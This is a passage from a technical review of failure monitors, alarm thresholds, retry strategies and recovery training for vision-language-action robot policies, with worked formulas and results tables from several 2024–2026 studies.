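With π0, methods trained on successes were as accurate as those trained on failures. With OpenVLA and π0.5, FIPER, which trains on successes, was the most accurate method. Failure data gave a large advantage only with Fast-WAM, where ReAP scored 18 points higher than FIPER. SAFE, which also trains on failures, lacked most of that advantage.

FIPER's alarms often came late, though. With OpenVLA, its first alarm came on average 81% of the way through a failed run (counting a missed failure as 100%), compared with 33% for ReAP. A late alarm may still stop the robot from continuing pointlessly, but it leaves less chance to prevent the failure.

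The low figures for STAC and Diff-DAgger may come partly from how their thresholds transferred to new runs. The thresholds were meant to allow false alarms in at most 25% of successful runs, but Liu and colleagues' published averages for π0 imply rates of about 78% for STAC and about 93% for Diff-DAgger. ReAP's performance in new settings may depend on which tasks and failures it saw in training, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, but this remains untested.

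ReAP was also tested on three real-robot tasks, with 40 runs each. Its balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. A different success-only method came within five points of it on each task: RND for the cloth, logpZO for the plates and FIPER for the cubes. These methods could do much worse on the other tasks, and FIPER scored 51% on the cloth, which is close to guessing. An engineer needs some failed runs to find out which of these monitors works, even though training them requires none.

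## Setting the alarm threshold of a runtime monitor

Even with a good risk score, a threshold that is too low makes the robot stop repeatedly for no reason, and one that is too high triggers the alarm only after the robot has failed. Engineers usually choose the threshold with conformal prediction, as they do for the planner, but here each calibration example is a whole run of the robot.

### A threshold that changes with time

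Risk scores rise and fall during a normal run. Suppose a robot's score during successful runs of moving a bowl averages 0.1 while it reaches, 0.5 while it closes the gripper and 0.2 while it carries the bowl. A fixed threshold has to be well above 0.5, say at 0.7, or many good grasps would raise an alarm. A score of 0.41 while carrying the bowl then raises no alarm, although it is about twice the average for that step.

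Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, therefore use functional conformal prediction, as Gu and colleagues did for SAFE. It replaces the single number with a curve over time. One version works as follows:

1. The engineer runs the policy, keeps the successful runs and records the score s_t at every time step t.
2. Software computes the average score μ_t and the typical spread w_t at each step.
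3. For each of n successful calibration runs, it finds the largest deviation from the average, D = max over t of (s_t − μ_t)/w_t.
4. The engineer chooses a false-alarm level α. The software sorts the n deviations and takes the k-th smallest as q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
5. In use, the monitor raises an alarm at the first step where s_t ≥ μ_t + q·w_t.

The band has only an upper edge because an unusually low risk score is no cause for concern. In the bowl example, suppose the spread is 0.05, 0.1 and 0.05 in the three phases and q is 2. The thresholds are then 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3. A run that scores 0.12, 0.62 and 0.41 passes the first two phases and raises an alarm in the third.

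The planner's proof also applies here. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, it leaves the band with probability at most α. For this to hold exactly, the averages and spreads in step 2 must come from different runs than the deviations in step 3.

Step 3 uses the largest deviation because a run has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each of 50 steps had its own threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate and the steps were independent, 92% of successful runs would raise at least one alarm (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Setting a 5% false-alarm rate for the whole run requires at least 19 successful calibration runs. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) had only 12 to 14 for each test on a real arm, so they couldn't set a rate below about 7%.

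This guarantee covers only successful runs. It doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs and 50 of them fail. Its monitor detects 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. The monitor therefore detects 40 failures, misses 10, and raises about 48 false alarms in the 950 successful runs. About 46% of its alarms are correct.

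In general, if π is the share of runs that fail, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The share of alarms that are correct falls as the policy gets better. If only 10 runs in 1,000 fail, the same monitor raises 8 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so 14% are correct. This problem tends to be hard to see in research tests because they need many failures to measure detection. In Podolinsky and colleagues' main simulated dataset, 58% of the runs failed. At that rate, 96% of the monitor's alarms would be correct.

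### Early alarms and accurate alarms

Allowing fewer false alarms requires a higher threshold, which a rising score takes longer to reach. A score that starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.1 per policy step reaches a threshold of 0.5 after three steps and a threshold of 0.8 after six. At 0.4 seconds per step, as in Podolinsky and colleagues' simulation, the higher threshold delays the alarm by 1.2 seconds, long enough for a bowl to fall.

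Podolinsky and colleagues measured this trade-off on 218 tasks from LIBERO-X, an extension of the LIBERO simulator. NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7, a VLA, controlled the robot. Their monitor, VLA-TuG, is a small network that reads the VLA's hidden states, as SAFE does. They count a failure as caught in time only if the alarm comes by the moment of failure.

The threshold was set in three ways: as one fixed number that limits false alarms, as a functional band, and by a joint method that also sets a minimum for failures caught in time. The table's percentages are averages over 14 splits of the tasks into seen and unseen. The joint method found a usable threshold in only seven splits, so its averages cover those seven.

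| Target for false alarms | Threshold | False alarms, seen tasks | Caught in time, seen tasks | False alarms, unseen tasks | Caught in time, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Fixed | 9.3 | 53.4 | 15.6 | 35.3 |
| 10% | Band | 9.8 | 33.9 | 14.9 | 26.3 |
| 20% | Fixed | 19.2 | 72.9 | 37.2 | 61.8 |
| 20% | Band | 18.0 | 54.4 | 30.7 | 47.0 |
| 20% | Joint | 10.4 | 58.1 | 15.5 | 37.0 |
| 30% | Fixed | 28.6 | 83.1 | 56.9 | 77.3 |
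| 30% | Band | 27.8 | 71.2 | 54.1 | 67.3 |
| 30% | Joint | 15.2 | 68.2 | 24.5 | 50.6 |

With a fixed threshold on seen tasks, raising the target from 10% to 30% increased the share of failures caught in time from 53% to 83%, but also tripled the false alarms.

The fixed threshold caught more failures in time than the band did at nearly the same false-alarm rate, which goes against the usual argument for a band. This may be partly because the band depends on elapsed time, and a slow run may still be grasping when most successful runs are already carrying the bowl. An engineer with some failed runs can test both kinds of threshold on them.

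### Setting a minimum for detection

The joint method, called Learn-then-Test, tests a list of candidate thresholds on both successful and failed calibration runs. Suppose the target is at most 20% false alarms, and a candidate raises false alarms in 8 of 80 successful runs. If its true rate were 20%, there would be about a 1% chance of seeing so few, so the candidate probably meets the target. The method runs a similar test on the failed runs for the share of failures caught in time. It requires stronger evidence for each threshold than a single test would because it tries many.

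With 90% confidence, every threshold that passes meets both targets on runs like those in the calibration set. If none passes, the method returns no threshold, and the engineer learns before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough or the calibration set is too small. Podolinsky and colleagues found no detection target that they could combine with a 10% false-alarm target in at least half of the 14 divisions. With a 20% false-alarm target, the highest detection target they could use was 35%.

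In the seven divisions with a threshold, both targets held on seen tasks. The guarantee doesn't apply to unseen tasks, where the false-alarm target held in five of the seven divisions and the detection target in four. The fixed threshold and the band each met the 20% false-alarm target on unseen tasks in only three of 14 divisions.

Much of this difference may arise because the joint method is more conservative. With a 20% target, its results are close to those of a fixed threshold with a 10% target. The fixed threshold also exceeded its 20% target on seen tasks in 6 of 14 divisions, but its guarantee applies to the average over calibration sets, and its average of 19.2% was within the target.

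Limiting both rates also sets a minimum for the share of alarms that are correct. Podolinsky and colleagues give a minimum of 71% for the 20% and 35% targets, but that figure depends on how often their simulated robot failed. For a robot that fails in 5% of runs, the same targets guarantee only that at least 8% of alarms are correct.

### Which moments count as failure

A better score would ease the trade-off, and three methods from 2026 try to produce one by changing how the monitor learns from failed runs. SAFE labels every step of a failed run as a failure. If the robot reaches for a bowl and grips it correctly but then drops it, SAFE labels the reach and the grip as failures too.

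Park and colleagues' method, Hide-and-Seek, finds the important moments without extra labels. Its training compares a failed run with a successful one and penalises the monitor unless the failed run's highest score is clearly above the successful run's highest score:

max(0, m − max s_failed + max s_successful)

where m is the required gap. With a gap of 1, peaks of 0.7 and 0.4 give a penalty of 0.7. The software also finds the sharpest jump in the failed run's score, treats it as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score after it above the average before it.

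Park and colleagues averaged balanced accuracy over false-alarm levels of 15, 20 and 25%. On unseen tasks in LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks, Hide-and-Seek reached 83% with OpenVLA and 89% with π0, compared with 78% and 80% for the simpler version of SAFE. On unseen tasks in VLABench, another simulator, it reached 71% with π0.5, about the same as a simple measure of distance between embeddings. On a real xArm 6 with π0.5, it reached 91% on unseen cube tasks and 97% on unseen kitchen tasks, compared with 80% and 88% for SAFE.

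*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) has a person mark the moment when the robot first clearly departs from the task. To save labour, it first trains the monitor on rough signals from the robot's actions, such as disagreement between successive action chunks or an arm that barely moves. The person then labels only the runs where this monitor is most uncertain, up to 15% of the total.

FailureSpot was tested on LIBERO-10, with three tasks for training and seven unseen ones. On the unseen tasks, its better version distinguished failing moments from normal ones with an ROC-AUC of 91% with π0, compared with 77% for the better version of SAFE. With π0-FAST it reached 86%, only two points above a version of STAC that compares single chunks. With OpenVLA it reached 67%, slightly below SAFE. OpenVLA predicts one action at a time, so it produces no overlapping chunks to compare.

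Most of the improvement came from the labels. With π0, the rough signals alone gave an ROC-AUC of 31%, worse than guessing. Adding labels for randomly chosen runs raised it to 78%, and labelling the most uncertain runs instead raised it to 91%. Ma and colleagues also report that at the most accurate threshold, the average alarm came before the average start of the failure. Some alarms could still have come too late, because very early ones would offset them in the average.

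Podolinsky and colleagues label failed runs in nearly the opposite way. They mark every step up to the failure as positive and leave out the steps after it, because they expect a monitor trained on those later steps to learn to recognise failures that have already happened, such as a dropped bowl. To compare labelling methods, they averaged the share of failures caught in time over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. On LIBERO-X tasks that required an unfamiliar skill, the average was 39% with their labels and 22% with labels on every step of the run. On new tasks with familiar skills, the gap was only two percentage points.

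These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams reward different behaviour. Ma and colleagues reward a monitor for keeping its score low until something goes wrong. Podolinsky and colleagues reward an alarm at any time before then, even at the first step, so their monitor can do better by learning which tasks the policy tends to fail. That could help a robot decide whether to start a task, but not which movement to correct.

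Catching failures in time remains difficult on real robots. On a Kinova arm performing eight tabletop tasks, VLA-TuG averaged 48% on seen tasks and 26% on unseen ones, where SAFE scored about the same. Random alarms would score about 20%, even if they all came in time. Podolinsky and colleagues used Gemini to label the failure times in the videos, for about one cent per failed run. When they moved those times one second later, SAFE overtook VLA-TuG on the real arm.

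### Changed lighting, objects and instructions

A threshold can fail when conditions change. On the unseen tasks in the table, a band calibrated for 20% false alarms produced 31%, and one calibrated for 30% produced 54%. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to prepare the monitor for such changes with contrast sets, which are familiar tasks altered in small, deliberate ways. They put an extra object on the tabletop or reword the instruction, run the policy again, and add the new runs to the monitor's training set, its calibration set or both.

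In simulation, training and calibration used LIBERO-Spatial, and testing used 2,406 runs from LIBERO-Plus, which changes the scenes and instructions. The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught. At a 10% false-alarm level, adding contrast sets to both training and calibration raised F1 from 0.81 to 0.90 with π0 and from 0.88 to 0.94 with OpenVLA.

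The tests also included a real Franka arm with new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions. The table gives F1 averaged over levels from 10 to 90%.

| Monitor | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Contrast sets in calibration only | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Contrast sets in training only | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Contrast sets in both | 0.54 | 0.81 |
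| An alarm on every run | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Most of the gain in F1 came from training, and new calibration data alone changed little. With π0, most runs failed, so raising an alarm on every run scored higher than any of the monitors, though it would make the robot useless.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also report higher ROC-AUC, including a rise from 26% to 38% for π0 on the real arm. They measure the area only over the false-alarm rates that their thresholds reached, so these figures are not comparable with ordinary ROC-AUC. Under this measure, a monitor can also score higher by reaching higher false-alarm rates.

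More variety didn't always help. Rajaprakash and colleagues tried varying the lighting (dim, bright and nearly dark), the tabletop (red, blue and marble) and the wording of instructions (passive voice). Pooling these changes generally gave a lower F1 than using only extra objects and simple rewordings.

Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets don't restore the conformal guarantee. Even if the new conditions matched the contrast sets, the guarantee would hold only on average over the whole mixture, like the planner's, so the false alarm rate in changed scenes could still exceed the chosen level.

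### Thresholds that adapt during use

Another approach is to keep adjusting the threshold after deployment. The software keeps the shape of the band and changes only its height q after each successful run:

q_new = q + γ(err − α)

Here err is 1 if the run raised a false alarm and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.2, a false alarm raises q by 0.19 and a successful run without an alarm lowers it by 0.01. So q stays level when one successful run in 20 raises an alarm.

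Adding up the changes over N successful runs with F false alarms gives

F/N − α = (q_end − q_start) / (γN)

If q stays between 0 and 4, the false-alarm rate over 1,000 successful runs must be within 4/(0.2 × 1,000) = 2 percentage points of the 5% target, so between 3% and 7%. This bound doesn't require the runs to be exchangeable, so it holds even if the family moves house halfway through. But it only limits the average over the whole period, so the robot may still raise many false alarms in the first week after the move. A larger γ makes the threshold adapt faster but also fluctuate more.

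The rule depends on how each run would have ended without an alarm, which nobody can observe if the robot stops at every alarm. If the software counted every alarm as correct, it would never raise q, and it would lower the threshold after each successful run without an alarm until the robot stopped all the time. A person therefore has to judge whether each alarm was correct, or let the robot continue under supervision after a random sample of alarms.

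*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Michelle Zhao et al., 2024) deals with missing feedback when a robot keeps learning from an expert whose behaviour may change. Its method, ConformalDAgger, builds an interval around the policy's predicted action. If the expert's action falls outside the interval, this counts as an error and the interval grows. A wide interval prompts the robot to ask for more help. When the expert starts doing the task differently, their actions begin to fall outside the interval, even if the policy still seems confident.

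The expert doesn't label every step, so the update must account for the probability p that a label arrives. When there is a label, the software can use γ/p in place of γ. Otherwise it leaves q unchanged. If the expert labels one step in five, each label counts five times as much, which keeps the average adjustment the same as if every step were labeled. This works only if p is never zero, so the robot sometimes has to ask even when it seems sure.

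After the expert's behaviour changed, ConformalDAgger requested more interventions than earlier uncertainty-based versions of DAgger and learned the new behaviour faster, both in simulation and on a real seven-jointed arm. However, its feedback is the expert's action at a single step, whereas a failure monitor gets at most one outcome per run and so adapts more slowly. Podolinsky and colleagues leave online updating to future work. Recalibrating their monitor takes less than two milliseconds, but getting a person to label the outcomes takes far longer.

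## Retrying a failed action

After an alarm, the easiest response is usually to try the same step again. Many policies never retry properly. After a missed grasp, the arm may move on to the microwave with an empty gripper, or repeat the same miss until time runs out.

### What policies do after a missed grasp

Yu and Qiu (2026) counted such failures in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, using a cheap open-source arm with loose joints and imprecise movements. They trained four policies on 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks: moving a pen, sorting coloured blocks, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder. Each policy attempted each task 20 times. Three of the policies are VLAs. The fourth is ACT, Zhao and colleagues' chunking policy, which has no vision-language model.

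Yu and Qiu define a recovery opportunity as a failure during a run, such as a dropped pen. The policy recovers if it restores a valid state and continues the task without help.

| Policy | Tasks completed | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 56% | 8 of 26 | 30.8% |
| Wall-X | 51% | 8 of 39 | 20.5% |
| ACT | 34% | 2 of 31 | 6.5% |
| SmolVLA | 33% | 1 of 31 | 3.2% |

With so few cases, the ten-point gap between π0.5 and Wall-X could easily be due to chance, but the gap between π0.5 and SmolVLA probably isn't. The rates also depend on the task. Six of π0.5's eight recoveries came from packing snacks, and it recovered in none of its eight opportunities in colour sorting. It isn't clear how Yu and Qiu decided which failures to count as opportunities. For example, ACT failed all 20 of its colour-sorting trials but had only seven opportunities there.

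Yu and Qiu sort failures into four types. In *grasp instability*, the gripper misses or drops the object. In a *repetition loop*, the arm repeats a movement without making progress. In a *state mismatch*, the policy continues as though an earlier step had worked, for instance by moving as if it were carrying an object it never picked up. In *precision misalignment*, the arm performs the right action in slightly the wrong place.

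Grasp instability and repetition loops each occurred in more than 90% of failed trials for all four policies. State mismatch varied more, from 46% for π0.5 to 98% for ACT. Yu and Qiu say they gave each failed trial a single main type, but these shares add up to far more than 100%, so they must have given many trials more than one type.

Policies also struggle in simulation, where hardware can't cause the failures. *LIBERO-RECOVER* started six policies from states produced by actual policy failures, and each policy's success rate fell to less than half its usual level. π0-FAST completed between 25% and 57% of tasks, depending on the task group, when it only had to repeat the failed action, and between 11% and 42% when it had to act differently.

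### Why the arm carries on

*FoRe* (Peng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) suggests two possible reasons why policies continue a task after a failed grasp. In most demonstrations, the object is in the gripper when the arm is raised, so a policy can learn to start carrying when its joints reach a certain position, whether or not it is holding anything. Demonstrations also contain few recoveries, so the policy may not have learned how to respond even if the camera shows an empty gripper. The paper does not test the two explanations separately.

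A policy that receives only the current image also has no record of what the robot has already tried. *MemBodied* (2026) tested this with a task in which the robot inserts batteries and checks their orientation on a meter. After a failed check, the meter returns to rest and the image no longer shows which orientation was wrong. A version of π0 without memory made a median of four further attempts and completed the task in 8 of the 20 runs that got this far. A policy with memory usually needed one further attempt and completed 20 of 23.

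Long action chunks make recovery harder because the robot waits longer before observing the scene again. In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, recovery rates fell in every task group as the chunk length rose from 4 to 32 actions.

### FoRe

One remedy is to put retries into the training data, as Hu and colleagues do in RaC. FoRe, by Peng and colleagues, instead uses a force sensor to detect when the gripper is empty and then calls a separate retry policy. It splits each demonstration at the point where the gripper grasps the object. One policy learns to approach and grasp, and another learns to carry and place. The retry policy is a third, which starts as a copy of the grasping policy.

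The controller reads the force ρ, after correcting it for the arm's own acceleration, and checks whether the current command is to grip or release. An engineer chooses a threshold ε that separates an empty gripper from a loaded one. The controller then follows four rules:

- If the grasping policy is active, the command is "grip" and ρ > ε, switch to the carrying policy.
- If the carrying policy is active, the command is still "grip" but ρ ≤ ε, switch to the retry policy.
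- If the retry policy is active and the gripper has regained contact, return to the carrying policy.
- If the carrying policy gives the command "release", return to the grasping policy for the next object.

Suppose an empty gripper reads up to 0.5 newtons, a held cup reads 2, and ε is 1. If the reading falls to 0.3 while the command is still "grip", the cup has slipped and the robot tries again. If the command is "release", the same reading means the robot has put the cup down on purpose.

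The retry policy needs practice at starting from a raised arm and an object still on the table. Peng and colleagues create this situation by moving the arm to a pose from early in the carrying stage and leaving the object where it was. The policy makes a group of attempts from there. Each attempt i gets a reward Rᵢ of 1 if the object stays in the gripper during a short lift, and 0 otherwise. Training then weights the attempt's actions by

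Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄

where R̄ is the group's average reward. If two of eight attempts succeed, R̄ is 0.25. Training makes the actions in the two successes more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and those in the six failures less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change.

Peng and colleagues added FoRe to π0.5 and to VLA-Adapter, another VLA. They tested both in the LIBERO simulator, in a version of LIBERO with a suction gripper, and on a real arm with a vacuum gripper. The tests on the real arm had 40 trials in each of three categories: simple tasks, cluttered scenes and longer jobs such as stacking plates. The table gives success rates in per cent.

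| Test | VLA-Adapter | with FoRe | π0.5 | with FoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 91.0 | 98.6 | 92.1 | 98.3 |
| LIBERO, one demonstration per task | 49.4 | 67.1 | 46.5 | 64.7 |
| Suction gripper | 69.2 | 87.6 | 85.9 | 92.4 |
| Suction gripper, one demonstration per task | 32.8 | 55.5 | 39.2 | 63.3 |
| Real arm | 26.7 | 51.7 | 48.3 | 70.0 |

Retries account for only part of this gain. With VLA-Adapter and the suction gripper, splitting the task between two policies and switching between them based on force raised success from 69.2% to 76.2% without any retries. Retrying with the ordinary grasping policy raised it to 82.4%, and retrying with a specially trained policy raised it to 87.6%. A robot that detects its empty gripper and reuses its ordinary grasping policy therefore gets more than half the benefit of retrying with the specially trained one.

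Success depended on both the grip command and the force signal. Without the grip command, the controller treated every deliberate release as a lost object, and success fell to 80.1%. Without the force signal, it never called the retry policy, and success fell to 74.3%.

FoRe can only detect a failure after the gripper has touched something. If the grasping policy keeps closing the gripper on empty air, the controller never reaches the carrying stage and never triggers a retry. A force reading also can't show that the robot has picked up the wrong cup.

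### When to stop retrying

FoRe's switching rules don't limit the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s = 0.6, the chance of at least one success is 84% with two attempts and 94% with three. But attempts at the same step are rarely independent. If a bowl is too wide for the gripper, every attempt will fail.

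Suppose a share u of scenes is impossible for the policy, and it succeeds with probability s per attempt in the rest. The chance of success within n attempts is then

(1 − u)(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

With u = 0.3 and s = 0.86, the first attempt still succeeds 60% of the time. Three attempts raise the success rate to only 70%, and no number of attempts can raise it higher. A robot's average success rate on first attempts is not enough to tell this case from the one where three attempts reach 94%.

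Each failure makes it more likely that the scene is impossible. By Bayes' rule, after k failures the probability is

u / (u + (1 − u)(1 − s)ᵏ)

The chance that the next attempt works, h, is s times the probability that the scene is possible.

| Failures so far | Chance the scene is impossible | Chance the next attempt works (h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 21% |
| 2 | 96% | 4% |
| 3 | 99% | 0.5% |

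Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on the alternative. Let c be the cost of an attempt, H the cost of handing the step to a person, and d the probability that the attempt causes damage costing D. Handing over now costs H. Trying once more and handing over only if that fails costs c + dD + (1 − h)H. The robot should therefore retry when

h > (c + dD)/H

Suppose an attempt takes half a minute and handing over takes an expected 3.2 minutes, as with the push-button door. If attempts do no damage, the threshold is 0.5/3.2, or about 16%. The robot should retry after one failure, when h is 21%, and call a person after two, when h is 4%. Now suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of knocking the bowl to the floor, which takes ten minutes to clear up. This adds 0.2 minutes to the expected time for an attempt and raises the threshold to 22%, so the robot should call a person after the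 first failure.

An engineer can measure h without knowing u or s by recording how often a second attempt succeeds after the first fails, and how often a third succeeds after the first two fail. Twenty failed first attempts should usually be enough to tell whether h is closer to 60% or 21%, since on average 12 of the second attempts would succeed at 60% and about 4 at 21%.

*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) provides some evidence on repeated attempts in simulation. Its method, Backtrack, predicts failure from a VLA's internal representations, much as SAFE does. When the predicted risk is too high, the controller moves the arm back along its recent path and lets the same policy try again. It reverses the movements the arm made, not those the policy commanded, so it doesn't try to undo a movement that was blocked, for example by the table.

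On LIBERO's long tasks, Backtrack raised success from 61.0% to 68.4% with SmolVLA, from 94.7% to 96.3% with π0.5 and from 85.3% to 92.4% with π0-FAST. Runs with and without Backtrack had twice the usual time limit, which included the time spent moving back. Doubling the limit alone added only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points, so most failing runs still fail when given more time.

Landeg and Tambe also varied the maximum number of retreats with π0.5. Success was 94.1% without retreats, 95.9% with at most one and 96.3% with at most three. Allowing one retreat therefore prevented about 31% of failures. If each further retreat prevented the same share of the remaining failures, allowing three would raise success to about 98%. The measured rate was lower, possibly because some scenes were impossible for the policy, but the experiment was too small to rule out a true rate of 98%.

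### Making the next attempt different

A retry is unlikely to succeed if the robot repeats the motion that just failed. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes a system in which a language model rewrites a robot's control code between rounds of trials. In a cube-stacking task, the code applied a fixed correction of 1.5 centimetres when reaching for a cube, so a retry could miss in the same way. The model changed the code to use no correction on the second attempt, and the robot grasped more cubes. But the code used the same number to position the cube on the stack, so the placements were now 1.5 centimetres off. Using separate numbers for grasping and placing fixed this, and success reached 83%.

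Learned policies can also repeat the same motion. Many VLAs that output tokens always choose the most probable ones, so the same image leads to the same motion. Drawing random samples instead may not help much. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) finds that VLAs fine-tuned on a task often put nearly all the probability on one motion.

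Where samples do differ, the robot can draw several and choose one before it moves. Suppose 60% of a policy's sampled motions would succeed, independently of each other. Of two samples, both are good in 36% of cases and exactly one is good in 48%. If the robot picks the good one with probability v in those cases, its success rate is

0.36 + 0.48v

Choosing at random (v = 0.5) gives 60%, the same as drawing one sample. A selector that is right 80% of the time gives 74%. Uncertainty-aware Policy Steering selects motions by predicting their outcomes, but simpler selectors can add much less delay.

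Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained small verifiers on a policy's own runs. For each simulated task, they recorded 100 runs of π0.5 and labelled every executed action chunk with the outcome of its run. The verifier is a network with about half a million parameters in its basic form. It learned to predict the probability that the run would succeed if the robot executed a given chunk and then continued as usual. The robot draws two chunks each time and executes the one with the higher predicted probability.

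On four LIBERO tasks, this raised success from 78.8% to 82.3%, while a random choice between two chunks gave 77.5%. The gain is small, so chance may explain part of it. On three real tasks, success rose from 44.7% to 67.3%. The verifier did better when it also received recent images and actions (82.3%, against 80.3% without them), which may help it avoid chunks that repeat a failed attempt.

Choosing between chunks increased the median time per decision in simulation from 681 to 718 milliseconds. When Hsieh and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, a large commercial model, as the verifier, each decision took 7.4 seconds and the success rate was no higher than with the small verifier. However, the small verifier needs new training data for every task.

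Jang and colleagues' method, MG-Select, needs no verifier. It works with policies that output tokens and compares the policy's predictions with and without some of its inputs. Let Pᵢ be the policy's probabilities for token i given everything it normally sees, and Qᵢ its probabilities when the software hides the instruction, the arm's position or both. The score of a candidate motion is

C = Σ KL(Qᵢ ‖ Pᵢ)

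where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the sum covers the first five tokens for π0-FAST. A high score means that the hidden information had a strong influence on the prediction. The robot executes the candidate with the highest score.

On a real arm with two kinds of unfamiliar object, choosing among sampled motions raised π0-FAST's success rate from 53% to 72% (from 17 to 23 successes in 32 trials). On familiar tasks, the rate rose from 38% to 48%, but in that comparison Jang and colleagues had also changed the policy's training. They tried many settings on each dataset and reported the best result, so an engineer who can't repeat this search should expect a smaller gain.

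In the SimplerEnv simulator, MG-Select with four candidates raised success from 46.9% to 50.3% and the time per decision from 616 to 880 milliseconds. RoboMonkey, a verifier built on a seven-billion-parameter model, reached 50.7% but took 1,195 milliseconds. In a simulated kitchen, going from four candidates to 64 hardly helped. Success was 43.8% with one candidate, 48.1% with four and 48.4% with 64.

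Both selection methods operate throughout a run, and neither study separately measured success after a failed grasp, so the methods' overall gains don't show how much selection improves a retry. Selection also can't help if every sampled motion reaches for the same wrong spot.

The robot then has to change what the policy sees or the instruction it receives. It can look from another side, which may reveal a handle that the bowl was hiding, or approach a different part of the rim. It can also reword the instruction, since a VLA may produce a different motion for "lift the bowl by its far edge" than for "pick up the bowl". A record of failed attempts helps the robot choose among these changes. Landeg and Tambe describe an earlier method, Bellman-Guided Retrials, that draws a new strategy when progress stalls and favours strategies unlike those that recently failed.

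### When a retry does harm

A missed grasp can push a bowl to the back of the counter, where the arm can't reach it. *LIBERO-RECOVER* reports that policies without recovery skills tend to repeat failed actions, often with increasingly serious consequences. In its hardest cases, the failure has moved another object into the way. No policy completed more than 13% of these cases in any task group.

Backtrack moves the arm back along the same path, but this doesn't restore the scene. The arm returns only approximately to its earlier position, and it doesn't put displaced objects back and may push them further on the way. Backtrack also reopens the gripper when it retraces a grasp, so a false alarm can make the robot drop an object it was holding correctly.

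False alarms matter most for policies that seldom fail. Let S and F be the shares of runs that succeed and fail without retries. If retrying rescues a fraction a of the failures and spoils a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by

aF − bS

so retrying helps only if b/a < F/S. π0.5 succeeded in 99.2% of runs on one group of LIBERO tasks, which makes S 124 times as large as F. If retries spoiled just 1% of its successes, they would do more harm than good even if they rescued every failure. SmolVLA succeeded in only 61% of the long tasks, so retries could spoil up to 0.64 successes in a hundred for every 1% of failures they rescued, measured as shares of each group.

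The alarm threshold and the length of the retreat can determine whether retreating before a retry raises or lowers the success rate. On the long tasks with π0.5, retreats of 50 steps at a risk threshold of 0.90 raised success by 0.8 percentage points. At the same threshold, retreats that continued until the predicted risk had fallen, up to a limit of 150 steps, lowered success by 1.9 points. Landeg and Tambe suggest that the longer retreats used up too much of the time limit.

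## Training policies to recover and retry

FoRe and Backtrack rely on a controller that detects a failure and interrupts the policy. A policy can also learn to recover and retry without such a controller if its training data contain examples.

### What clean demonstrations leave out

Hu and colleagues distinguish two ways a person can fix a task that is going wrong. A recovery returns the robot to a state that the demonstrations passed through earlier, while a correction moves it to one that they reach later. For example, if a robot is pushing a hanger into a shirt and the hanger catches on the outside of the collar, the person can pull it back to where it was before the attempt (a recovery) or work it into the collar from where it is stuck (a correction).

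Hu and colleagues studied a 1% sample of episodes from the DROID dataset and found that corrections were more common than recoveries (16.6% versus 3.7%). Such data gives a policy few examples of corrections and very few of someone going back to start a step again.

Hu and colleagues argue that recovering is easier to learn than completing a step. When a robot puts a shirt on a hanger, the hanger can start almost anywhere above the shirt, but it has to go through the collar in one particular way. Returning to a starting position therefore needs less precision than inserting the hanger, and should need less training data.

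A simple model shows how much this could help. Let s be the probability that the policy completes a step from a familiar state, and ρ the probability that it gets back to a familiar state after a failed attempt. If attempts are independent and time is unlimited, the policy eventually completes the step with probability

s + (1 − s)ρs + ((1 − s)ρ)²s + … = s / (1 − (1 − s)ρ)

With s = 0.6, a policy that never recovers completes 60% of steps, and one that recovers from 80% of its failures completes 88%. To match that 88%, a policy with one chance to finish directly from the bad state would have to succeed 71% of the time. The benefit of recovery grows with the length of the task. Over five such steps, the success rate is 8% without recovery and 53% with it. Real gains will be smaller, because attempts at the same step are rarely independent.

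### RaC

RaC, Hu and colleagues' method, collects recoveries and corrections in equal measure. It works as follows:

1. Operators record ordinary demonstrations, and an engineer trains a first policy on them.
2. The robot runs this policy while an operator watches and takes over when a failure seems imminent.
3. The operator first moves the robot back to a familiar state.
4. From there, the operator completes the current sub-task.
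5. The episode ends, even if later sub-tasks remain.
6. The engineer adds the operator's actions to the dataset and trains a new policy on everything collected so far. The cycle then repeats from step 2.

The operator takes over by holding a button on a virtual-reality controller. A heat map on the camera picture shows the operator which gripper positions were common in the original demonstrations. The robot's own actions enter the dataset only if it completed the whole task without help.

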